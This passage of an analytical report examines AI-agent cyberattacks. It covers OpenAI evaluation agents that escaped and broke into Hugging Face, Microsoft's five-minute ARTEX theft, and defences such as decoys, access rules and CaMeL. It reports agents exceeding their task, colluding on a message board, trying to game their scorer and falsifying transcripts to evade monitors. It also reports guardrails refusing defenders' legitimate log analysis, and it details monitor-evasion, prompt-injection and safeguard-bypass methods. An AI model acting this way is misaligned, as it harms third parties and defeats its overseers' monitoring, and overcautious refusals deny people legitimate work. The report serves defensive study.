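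It is hard to know how well the containment would have worked if the agents had still been fully active. Many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that outside investigators identified. Activity was falling before Hugging Face cut the connection.

### Speed, numbers and persistence

Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian quotes at length in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of about one every 22 seconds. The daily totals in the table come from noze and add up to 17,613, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

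| Day | Recovered actions | Average per minute | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 | Escape and setting up communications |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 | Looking for a way in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 | Break-in and spread through the servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 | Use of stolen credentials |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 | Copying data and cleaning up |

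Even on the busiest day, the agents acted slowly compared with a worm like Slammer, and a person can type five commands a minute for a while. The figures understate the agents' work, because Hugging Face recovered the actions mainly from logs on one outside computer that the agents used as a base. Still, the figures show no sign that each step happened too fast for people to respond.

An engineer who received a clear alert when the agents obtained the first credentials, at 04:38 on 11 July, could have acted that morning and prevented most of the damage. The agents took 26 minutes to share the credentials on the message board and another 11 hours to run their first command on a Hugging Face server. According to noze, they then took less than four hours to gain full control of one server, and under seven to obtain administrator access to several groups of servers.

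People could not match the amount of work or its duration. Several hundred agents tried different approaches at the same time, for days. Hugging Face said that most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). Each failure uses up a human attacker's time and patience, but it matters very little to a large group of agents, which needs only one success.

The agents' persistence also made each block less effective. They often worked in temporary computing environments and rebuilt their tools each time. When Hugging Face's systems blocked one channel, the agents switched to another, and they returned to leads that had failed earlier. They also got around OpenAI's repair of its package store in less than two days. A fixed-response tool that blocks one route therefore delays the attacker, and the defender has to use that time to remove the attacker altogether.

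Repeated attempts give a monitor more chances to detect an attack, but here the failed attempts also made the successful ones harder to find. Hugging Face describes this as the main difficulty, because its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. The agents also sent instructions and stolen data through ordinary public websites, so a filter based on an address's reputation would let the traffic through.

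A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services was in a test mode, which simulates commands without carrying them out. Outside test mode, such commands could have deleted data as soon as the agents had access.

### Agents that read the logs

Hugging Face's use of a language model for triage was non-agentic. The company says the model sorted signals and people responded to the results, so it worked as a question-answering tool. The company has not published the model's catch rate, false alarm rate or running time.

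Hugging Face used what it calls analysis agents to investigate the intrusion afterwards. They went through the log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the sequence, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from misleading traces. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It does not describe how freely the agents chose their own steps, so they could have been anything from a fixed script that calls a model to fully agentic defenders.

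Some of the work would have been difficult for a fixed tool. The agents had compressed and encrypted much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out how to decode the messages. An inline filter that looked for passwords in outgoing data would also have missed the encoded ones.

Using agents here was also much less risky than using them to fight an intruder, because they worked on records of past events and a mistake would mainly have produced a wrong conclusion that someone could correct. But the records could mislead them. Lee describes logs full of benchmark code that looked like malware and the attacking agents' monologues. An investigating agent might spend a long time on such false leads, or obey instructions in the log.

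### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to run this analysis on leading commercial models through their providers' online services. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs consisted of real attack commands and malicious code. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and reports that their guardrails treated analysing an exploit like launching one.

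The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with weights anyone can download, made by the Chinese developer Z.ai. It ran the model on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. It has not said how long the refusals delayed it.

The incident shows how false alarms can hinder defenders. OpenAI had removed its safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack, while other safeguards obstructed the people investigating it. Google's probes similarly misflagged some harmless questions about cybersecurity. More training would solve only part of this problem, because an attacker and an investigator may submit exactly the same code, and a guardrail that reads only the text cannot distinguish between them. A provider could verify the identity of security teams in advance and apply different thresholds to them.

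Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Attackers can use such models too, so this advice reduces defenders' disadvantage without giving them an advantage. Hugging Face does not conclude that providers should drop their guardrails.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they disclose any removal that was important to their conclusions.

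About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined it. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical but joined because it would help the other agents.

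Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how to deceive the program that scored their answers. Neither company had assumed this purpose. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's belief that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the string of characters that counted as a correct answer. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, which it did not do. A defender who guarded only what a sensible attacker would want might well have overlooked the data these agents were after.

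Wijk and colleagues also describe how the agents divided the work, which would make the attack hard for many monitors to detect. One agent coordinated much of the earlier research by sending hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of them. Another found the Hugging Face credentials, and a third was the first to run commands on the company's servers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A monitor that examines one agent's session covers only that agent's contribution, which may look like a minor violation. To detect the whole attack, it would have to compare sessions or read the message board.

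The investigators also found that the agents had developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, which is a problem for monitors that rely on transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained such falsifications, all on a small scale. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that finally reach its graders and monitors. Both claims could be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts that the investigators received, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. Either way, a monitor should take its record of commands from a machine that the agents cannot change.

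### Testing the missing safeguards afterwards

OpenAI concluded from evidence about three safeguards that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

Its cybersecurity classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers, because ExploitGym requires working attacks and the classifiers exist to block those. They would have flagged both an agent that did its assigned task honestly and one that broke into Hugging Face. That is acceptable on a public product, where the system would refuse both. In an evaluation of attacking skills, however, the classifiers would flag every run, so their flags would not distinguish a break-in from the assigned work.

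OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. With Codex's instructions and surrounding software, the rate fell to less than 1% of what it was under the simpler setup used for research models. OpenAI calls the three experiments preliminary and gives a figure only for this one. The figure measures the agents' behaviour, not a monitor's ability to detect it. If participation had fallen in the same proportion, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. That might still have been enough, because a single agent found both the working credentials and the first way to extract data from Hugging Face.

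In the remaining test, OpenAI ran auto-review, the action reviewer in Codex, on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI does not report the number of records, the exact share of dangerous actions flagged, or the false alarm rate.

Even if the share was high, replaying old records can't show how the agents would have reacted to being blocked by the reviewer. They would probably have looked for another way, as they did with every other obstacle. In ordinary use, auto-review also examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox, whereas the agents' main route led through a package store that they were allowed to use. OpenAI does not explain whether its product would have sent requests to the package store to the reviewer.

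The number of agents also matters. With a 1% miss rate and a limit of three denials, one persistent agent has about a 3% chance of getting a dangerous action through. If 700 agents try and the errors are independent, about 21 will succeed, and they can tell the others how if they share a message board. A limit on denials would have to count attempts across all the agents.

Elastic, which sells security software, made a similar comparison by matching its existing detection rules to the stages of the attack. This can show that a rule covers a technique, but not that people would respond to the alert in time. Hugging Face's own tools also produced signals during the attack, and those signals did not lead to a timely response.

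OpenAI's strongest claim is that the system it had in place by August to monitor the agents' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents wanted to falsify their commands but showed no interest in manipulating their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved its detection of these behaviours after studying the incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise a new kind of attack. A day's notice would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the staff had two weeks' notice.

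### The promised monitoring

OpenAI's plan addresses both that weakness and detection. The table shows the status of the main changes to monitoring and response, as OpenAI described them in August 2026.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of written reasoning in frontier models' training and evaluations | Expanded, with the goal of covering every workload connected to tools |
| Notification of staff within 30 minutes, and round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts | Connected to the monitors; the 30 minutes are a goal |
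| Pausing the activity if staff who are paged cannot establish a false alarm within 30 minutes | Expected of the teams |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page | In development |
| A tool to halt a type of agent or evaluation across the whole company | In development |
| More sensors on machines, and decoys that reveal an intruder | Being added |
| Rules on which behaviour requires escalation, and how severe it is | In development |

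OpenAI set no completion dates for the unfinished parts. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the plan, so the information about its status comes from OpenAI.

The decoys resemble the tripwires Tallinn suggested in 2011. Lee strongly recommends decoys because agents have difficulty telling a fake password or server from a real one. Agents that search everything they can reach may set off decoys without any harmful plan, so an alert needs some investigation.

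The rule on pausing is probably the most important change. In June the on-call staff could let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have to pause the run unless they established that the alert was false. False alarms would therefore take more staff time. If 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff receive 20 false alerts, which take ten hours to check at half an hour each. OpenAI has not published the monitor's actual false alarm rate.

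If the new system meets its targets, OpenAI should pause a suspicious run within about an hour of a severe alert. On 19 July, the agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a pause within an hour would have stopped them first. An hour would still be too long to prevent some harms. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after obtaining them.

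## AI-run intrusions that finish in minutes: alarms, fixed access rules and defending agents

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion in which an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching for leaked credentials to copying secrets from a company's cloud storage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days, which left people time to respond. OpenAI's new goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes would have been far too slow for the five-minute intrusion.

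### The five-minute case

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX, a free program for automated security testing, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets. These are passwords that one program uses to sign in to another, and developers sometimes publish them by mistake. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026), an article promoting the secret-detection company GitGuardian, gives the stages:

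1. The agent searched public code on GitHub and found a secret belonging to a company's application.
2. It used the secret to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, as that application.
3. It sent a batch of requests to Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys. They failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface.
4. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the correct version, without human help.

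Data began to leave Key Vault five minutes after the search started. Help Net Security names ARTEX as the software behind the intrusion, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft's later report attributes the intrusion only to agentic software in general.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this is one observed case, not an average. Other intrusions take much longer. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions one at the security company Barracuda that began with an unused cloud key and spread to about ten cloud accounts over 44 hours before anyone detected it.

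The agent in Microsoft's case signed in with a valid secret, so it did not have to break any software, and detectors that look for failed logins or password guessing had nothing to flag.

Such secrets are easy to find. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code during 2025. More than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Deleting a secret from the current version of a program does not help much, because GitHub keeps the earlier versions and the secret works until someone revokes it.

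GitGuardian also tested ARTEX on a simulated code repository containing nine credentials, some in old versions of the code. The agent found eight in every run where it investigated, and it started looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions did not mention credentials. The model then declined to use them, so the test measured only discovery.

### What the agents automate

ARTEX divides an attack among several language-model agents. According to Cybersecurity360, one turns the operator's objective into goals that the program can verify. A planner reads a database of the machines and weaknesses found so far and assigns short tasks to workers, which carry them out with ordinary hacking tools. Each new finding goes into the database and prompts the planner to decide what to do next. The operator does not need to approve each step.

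An earlier campaign depended more on people. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is Chinese state-sponsored, had used the coding agent Claude Code to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including exploring networks, writing attack code, testing stolen credentials and sorting the data. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each campaign. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of a security company and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

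Only a few of these intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts.

A developer can do this only if the attackers use its service. ARTEX works with any language model, including downloadable models altered to remove their refusals, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis. No AI company's classifiers check such a model, so the organisations under attack have to stop the attack themselves.

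The table compares the five-minute case with three others from autumn 2026. Storm-0940 and Storm-3168 are Microsoft's names for groups of attackers.

| Intrusion | Fastest reported stage | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked application secret | Five minutes from search to data theft | First requests to Key Vault, corrected in 28 seconds |
| Internet provider | Seven minutes from first detected activity to customer records | Direct outgoing connections, replaced by a relay |
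| Storm-3168 | More than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes | Deletion of databases, and some other operations that protective locks blocked |
| Storm-0940 | Up to 2,900 failed sign-ins a minute | Most of the targeting |

Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* reports that Microsoft found AI assistance in parts of the operation against the internet provider but could not establish that the operation was fully autonomous. Microsoft's main evidence of AI was how quickly the attackers diagnosed a blocked connection and built a way around it, since nobody could have scripted that response in advance.

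The agents do not always recover from errors this well. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that Storm-3168 also used an interface version the target did not support, so its attempts to delete databases failed.

Storm-0940 failed far more often, with more than 151,000 failed sign-ins against 327 accounts at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. Across its wider campaign, the group still gained lasting privileged access at many organisations, in several cases within three hours of first targeting them.

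The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found a similar pattern, reporting on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, with breaches at some organisations and outages at others. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes agents that look for systems exposed to the internet, try lists of weak passwords and misuse the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The weaknesses were not new, but Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers had become faster and more persistent, at low cost.

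These attacks are also conspicuous. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that such tools "trade stealth for speed", producing heavy traffic and touching almost everything they find. ARTEX does not try to hide its activity by default. The NCSC warned that future tools may be quieter. An attacker who already holds a valid secret also needs few requests.

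### What could have stopped the theft in five minutes

An alarm that relies on an analyst to act would almost certainly have been too late. The agent searched GitHub, where the company could not observe it, so the company's logs would have shown nothing until the agent signed in. If it signed in two minutes into the attack, three minutes remained. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* notes that an analyst who met a five-minute target for acknowledging alerts would have opened this one after the data had started to leave.

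Automatic containment removes that wait. When a detector is confident enough, a fixed rule locks an account, ends its sessions or cuts a machine off from the network. This can take seconds. The failed requests to Key Vault could have triggered such a rule, leaving it 28 seconds to act. However, an ordinary program also makes such errors after a faulty update, and locking its account could stop a working service.

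The lock also has to block access the agent already has. Revoking an application secret prevents new sign-ins, but a temporary access token issued earlier may keep working until it expires. In the Storm-3168 case, Microsoft found five tokens issued to the identity that carried out the deletions. A containment rule that revoked only the secret could have left those tokens usable.

Attackers can also exploit a containment rule to disrupt the organisation that set it. At its peak, Storm-0940 made about nine failed sign-ins a minute on each of the 327 accounts, if it spread them evenly. A rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords would then have locked all 327 in just over a minute, stopping the guessing but also keeping the real users out.

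Revoking a secret as soon as it leaks is more promising because the response can begin before an attack. GitHub automatically scans public code for secrets and raises an alert when it finds one, according to Infobae. If software also revoked the secret, an agent that found it later could not use it. GitGuardian advises teams to first check which applications depend on a secret, because revoking it can cause an outage. A company could keep a list of these applications up to date so that nobody has to compile one after a leak.

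An access rule refuses any request outside the permissions someone has set, so it doesn't have to recognise the leak or the attack. If an application needs three of the 400 secrets in a company's vaults, the rule can allow it those three and refuse the other 397, whoever holds the application's password. The rule is an inline check, so the agent's speed makes no difference.

Eurasia Review gives the example of a software vendor hired to organise one customer's engineering drawings. The vendor's account legitimately reads thousands of files overnight, then requests a drawing that belongs to another customer. A monitor that flags unusual volume would probably miss one more file. A file service that enforces the limits of the vendor's assignment refuses the request without having to determine whether the vendor made a mistake or lost its password.

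The table shows what each response needs to know and whether it could have prevented the theft.

| Response | What it must know beforehand | Result in the five-minute case |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for an analyst | The application's normal behaviour | Almost certainly too late |
| Lock after suspicious activity | A sign that distinguishes attackers from faulty programs | In time if triggered at sign-in or soon after the failed requests |
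| Revocation after a leak | What secrets look like and which programs use them | In time if finished before the agent signed in |
| Access rule | Which secrets each application needs, and from where | In time for every request outside those permissions |

The access rule is the best of these, but it cannot protect secrets that the application needs, so the agent could still steal the three in the example. The company could narrow the rule by accepting requests only from its own servers, or it could remove the reusable secret. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities, which let a cloud application prove its identity without developers having to store a password. An agent that controls the application's server could still act as the application, but finding the application's code on GitHub would no longer be enough.

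Setting permissions this narrowly takes a lot of work. Companies often grant broad access because it is convenient and nobody knows exactly what an old application needs. If the rules are too strict, staff will request exceptions, and each exception may give an intruder a way in.

Storm-3168's attack provides some evidence that access rules can limit damage. The attacker used a stolen identity with permission to delete storage accounts and attempted a deletion about every four seconds. It deleted most of the accounts it targeted, but resource locks and deletion protection blocked some operations. Someone must remove a resource lock before deleting the resource, so the lock helps only if the stolen identity cannot remove it.

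Another identity in that attack spent about 15.5 hours exploring the company's cloud systems, making a successful request roughly every three minutes. If most of this exploration came before the deletions, an alarm triggered by it could have given an analyst hours to respond.

### Decoys

A decoy can provide a much clearer trigger for containment. For example, a company can publish a false application secret and block anyone who tries to use it. No employee or ordinary program has a reason to sign in with it, so false alarms should be rare. Some will still occur because companies such as GitGuardian test whether published secrets work.

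@IT reports that Microsoft recommends decoy servers and false credentials, and found that they reduced attack traffic and detected attackers accurately. Microsoft also suggests "tarpits", which answer very slowly, and false evidence of success that leads an agent to stop. A tarpit delays the harm but does not speed up the response.

Amazon has used decoys on a larger scale. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, its decoy servers imitated services that run language models, according to Black Engineer. Attacking agents sent these servers requests containing records of the agents' own campaigns. These records may include false claims, as Anthropic found with Claude, so Eurasia Review recommends checking a claimed theft against the victim's records. Eurasia Review adds that Amazon separated what its sensors observed from activity elsewhere that it could not confirm.

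Blocking the address that touches a decoy may achieve little, since ARTEX users often change addresses. A better response to the alarm would be to protect the real secrets, for example by replacing every credential stored near the decoy. But an agent that finds a real secret first may never try the decoy.

### CaMeL, a fixed-rule defence for a company's own agents

Access rules can also restrict the AI agents that a company uses itself. These agents read emails, web pages and documents, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called prompt injection. A rule that only limits which agents can send email does not prevent this, because an agent with permission may still send email to the wrong person.

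Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed CaMeL as a remedy in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It separates the planning of a task from the reading of untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
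2. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns the address and the name. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and carries these labels over to any value calculated from them.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that someone wrote beforehand. If a rule forbids the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

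The privileged model never reads the notes, so an attacker who edits them cannot add a step to the program, but could still replace Bob's address with another one. The labels guard against this, since a rule can let the interpreter send a document only to people already allowed to read it.

The models in CaMeL may make mistakes or follow the planted text, but the security check does not depend on a model recognising an attack. The reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex, by contrast, have to judge whether an action is dangerous.

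Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks and prompt injections in areas such as email and banking. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also needed nearly three times as many tokens, so each task cost more.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules. A rule that allows payments to any address in a company's records will also allow payments to an address that an attacker has added. CaMeL does not prevent false content, so text planted in a document can still make a summary of it misleading. Users may also start approving blocked actions without reading them, as they did with Claude Code's permission requests.

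*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) later applied the same separation to agents that operate a computer through its screen. This is harder because such agents normally look at the screen before choosing each step. Before the system reads any untrusted content, the planner writes a program with branches for the situations it expects. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It prevented planted instructions from adding steps, but an attacker could still change what appeared on the screen to make the program take the wrong branch.

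CaMeL would not have stopped the five-minute theft, because the attackers ran their own agent and had no reason to restrict it. The cloud service would have needed its own access rules.

### The case for defending agents

Fixed rules cover the situations their authors expected, but much of the security industry argues that defenders also need agents. In the five-minute case, an agent could have checked whether the application had ever used that address, looked up who owned the application and searched GitHub for the application's secret. An analyst could have done the same, but probably not within three minutes.

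The attack on the internet provider supports this view. Blocking direct outgoing connections delayed the intruders only until they set up a relay. They also sent data out through webhook and notification services, which many ordinary programs use. A defending agent might find the relay and propose a way to close it, as one would expect from Branwen's argument against tool AI.

An agent can also reduce the number of alarms people have to examine. In the earlier example of a million actions a day, a detector raised 1,009 alarms, nine of them real. Suppose an agent investigates each alarm for two minutes, correctly dismisses 98% of the false alarms and confirms eight of the nine real attacks. It passes on 28 alarms instead of 1,009, and about 29% of them are real instead of 0.9%. An analyst who needs five minutes per alarm could check them all in under two and a half hours instead of 84. With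 enough computers, the agent could investigate all the alarms in parallel.

Many of the companies making this argument sell the products it recommends. Microsoft promotes Project Perception and Microsoft 365 E7 on its security blog by arguing that security "must move at" the speed of agents. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 campaign and presented this as a reason to develop such abilities for defence. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, emphasises automatic revocation. Their incident reports may still be accurate, but a company that profits from the threat has little reason to highlight cheap remedies or unsuccessful attacks.

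Speed figures, such as IBM's claim that its ATOM agents resolve many incidents within seconds, do not show whether the agents chose the right response or whether a simple rule would have done as well. A fair trial would run the same intrusions, including some designed to mislead the agent, against a defending agent and against well-configured access rules. It would count the thefts each prevented and the legitimate work each interrupted.

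Eurasia Review suggests a simpler test for companies that buy automated services. The company gives the service harmless test records, including some outside its assignment. It then checks whether the service can finish its work and whether the system blocks every request for the records outside the assignment. The same test could check a defending agent's permissions.

### What a defending agent adds to the risk

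The 98% accuracy in the example still leaves 20 false alarms a day. An analyst can examine them in less than two hours if the agent only passes them on. If the agent is allowed to act on them, it disconnects 20 legitimate users or programs a day, and the remaining real attack still gets through.

A defending agent's privileges may cause more harm than its mistakes, because an attacker who stole the agent's identity would have the same powers. Biometric Update's account of Storm-3168 shows how an overprivileged machine identity can make destructive commands appear authorised.

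Defending agents also read material that attackers control. An intruder could put instructions in a file name or error message and wait for the agent to read the log. Hugging Face's analysis agents faced the same risk, but they did not control the company's defences.

CaMeL could protect a defending agent from such instructions, but it would limit the agent's freedom to change its approach in response to what it finds in the logs, which is the main reason for using an agent instead of a fixed rule. The privileged model has to write its plan before the system reads the untrusted logs.

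Attackers also target the software used to build agents. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of one such package, Microsoft Agent Framework, on PyPI, where developers download Python software. The Romanian article *Un program oficial Microsoft a fost compromis de hackeri* reports that the code tried to collect passwords and access keys. PyPI's administrators quarantined the first version after about 31 minutes. Two minutes later, the attackers published the second, which stayed available for about eight minutes. Based on normal download rates, developers may have installed the two versions about 150 times. A company that built its defending agent with this package could have given its keys to the attackers.

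### Less authority for actions that are harder to undo

Companies can use a defending agent while limiting what it can do. Knack and Burke call for explicit limits on irreversible actions, which suggests giving the agent less authority as its actions become harder to undo. The table shows how a company might apply this.

| Action | How hard it is to undo | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read selected logs | Nothing to undo, though the logs may be confidential | The agent |
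| Delay a request for a few minutes | Ends automatically | The agent or a fixed rule |
| Lock an account or isolate an ordinary machine | Easy, but interrupts work | The agent, within a limit on number and duration |
| Replace a password used by many applications | May take hours to repair | A person |
| Delete data or erase a machine | May be impossible | A person, with a second person's approval |

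These limits should be set as access rules in the systems that the agent controls. If they exist only in the agent's instructions, an attacker who misleads the agent can also mislead it about the limits. *AI agents must be given limited access to network* (Aryan, 2026) reports that Microsoft executive Mike Yeh similarly recommends that AI agents in general have, by default, only the privileges each task requires.

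An action's effects also depend on where the agent takes it. Isolating an office laptop is a nuisance, but isolating a computer that controls hospital equipment could injure someone before anyone reverses it. Reversible actions can also add up. If a false alarm leads an agent to isolate 500 machines, the company may have to stop work, even if isolating any one of them would cause little disruption. The limit on how many machines an agent may isolate therefore needs to apply to all its copies combined, for the same reason that OpenAI would have needed to count denied attempts across all 700 attacking agents.

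The main difficulty is that a person may take too long to approve a drastic response. A temporary hold can give them time. In the five-minute case, the vault could have delayed the application's first request from an unfamiliar address for ten minutes while an agent gathered information. The agent could safely be allowed to extend the hold, but releasing it should require more evidence or a person's approval, because the company cannot take back data once an intruder has copied it.
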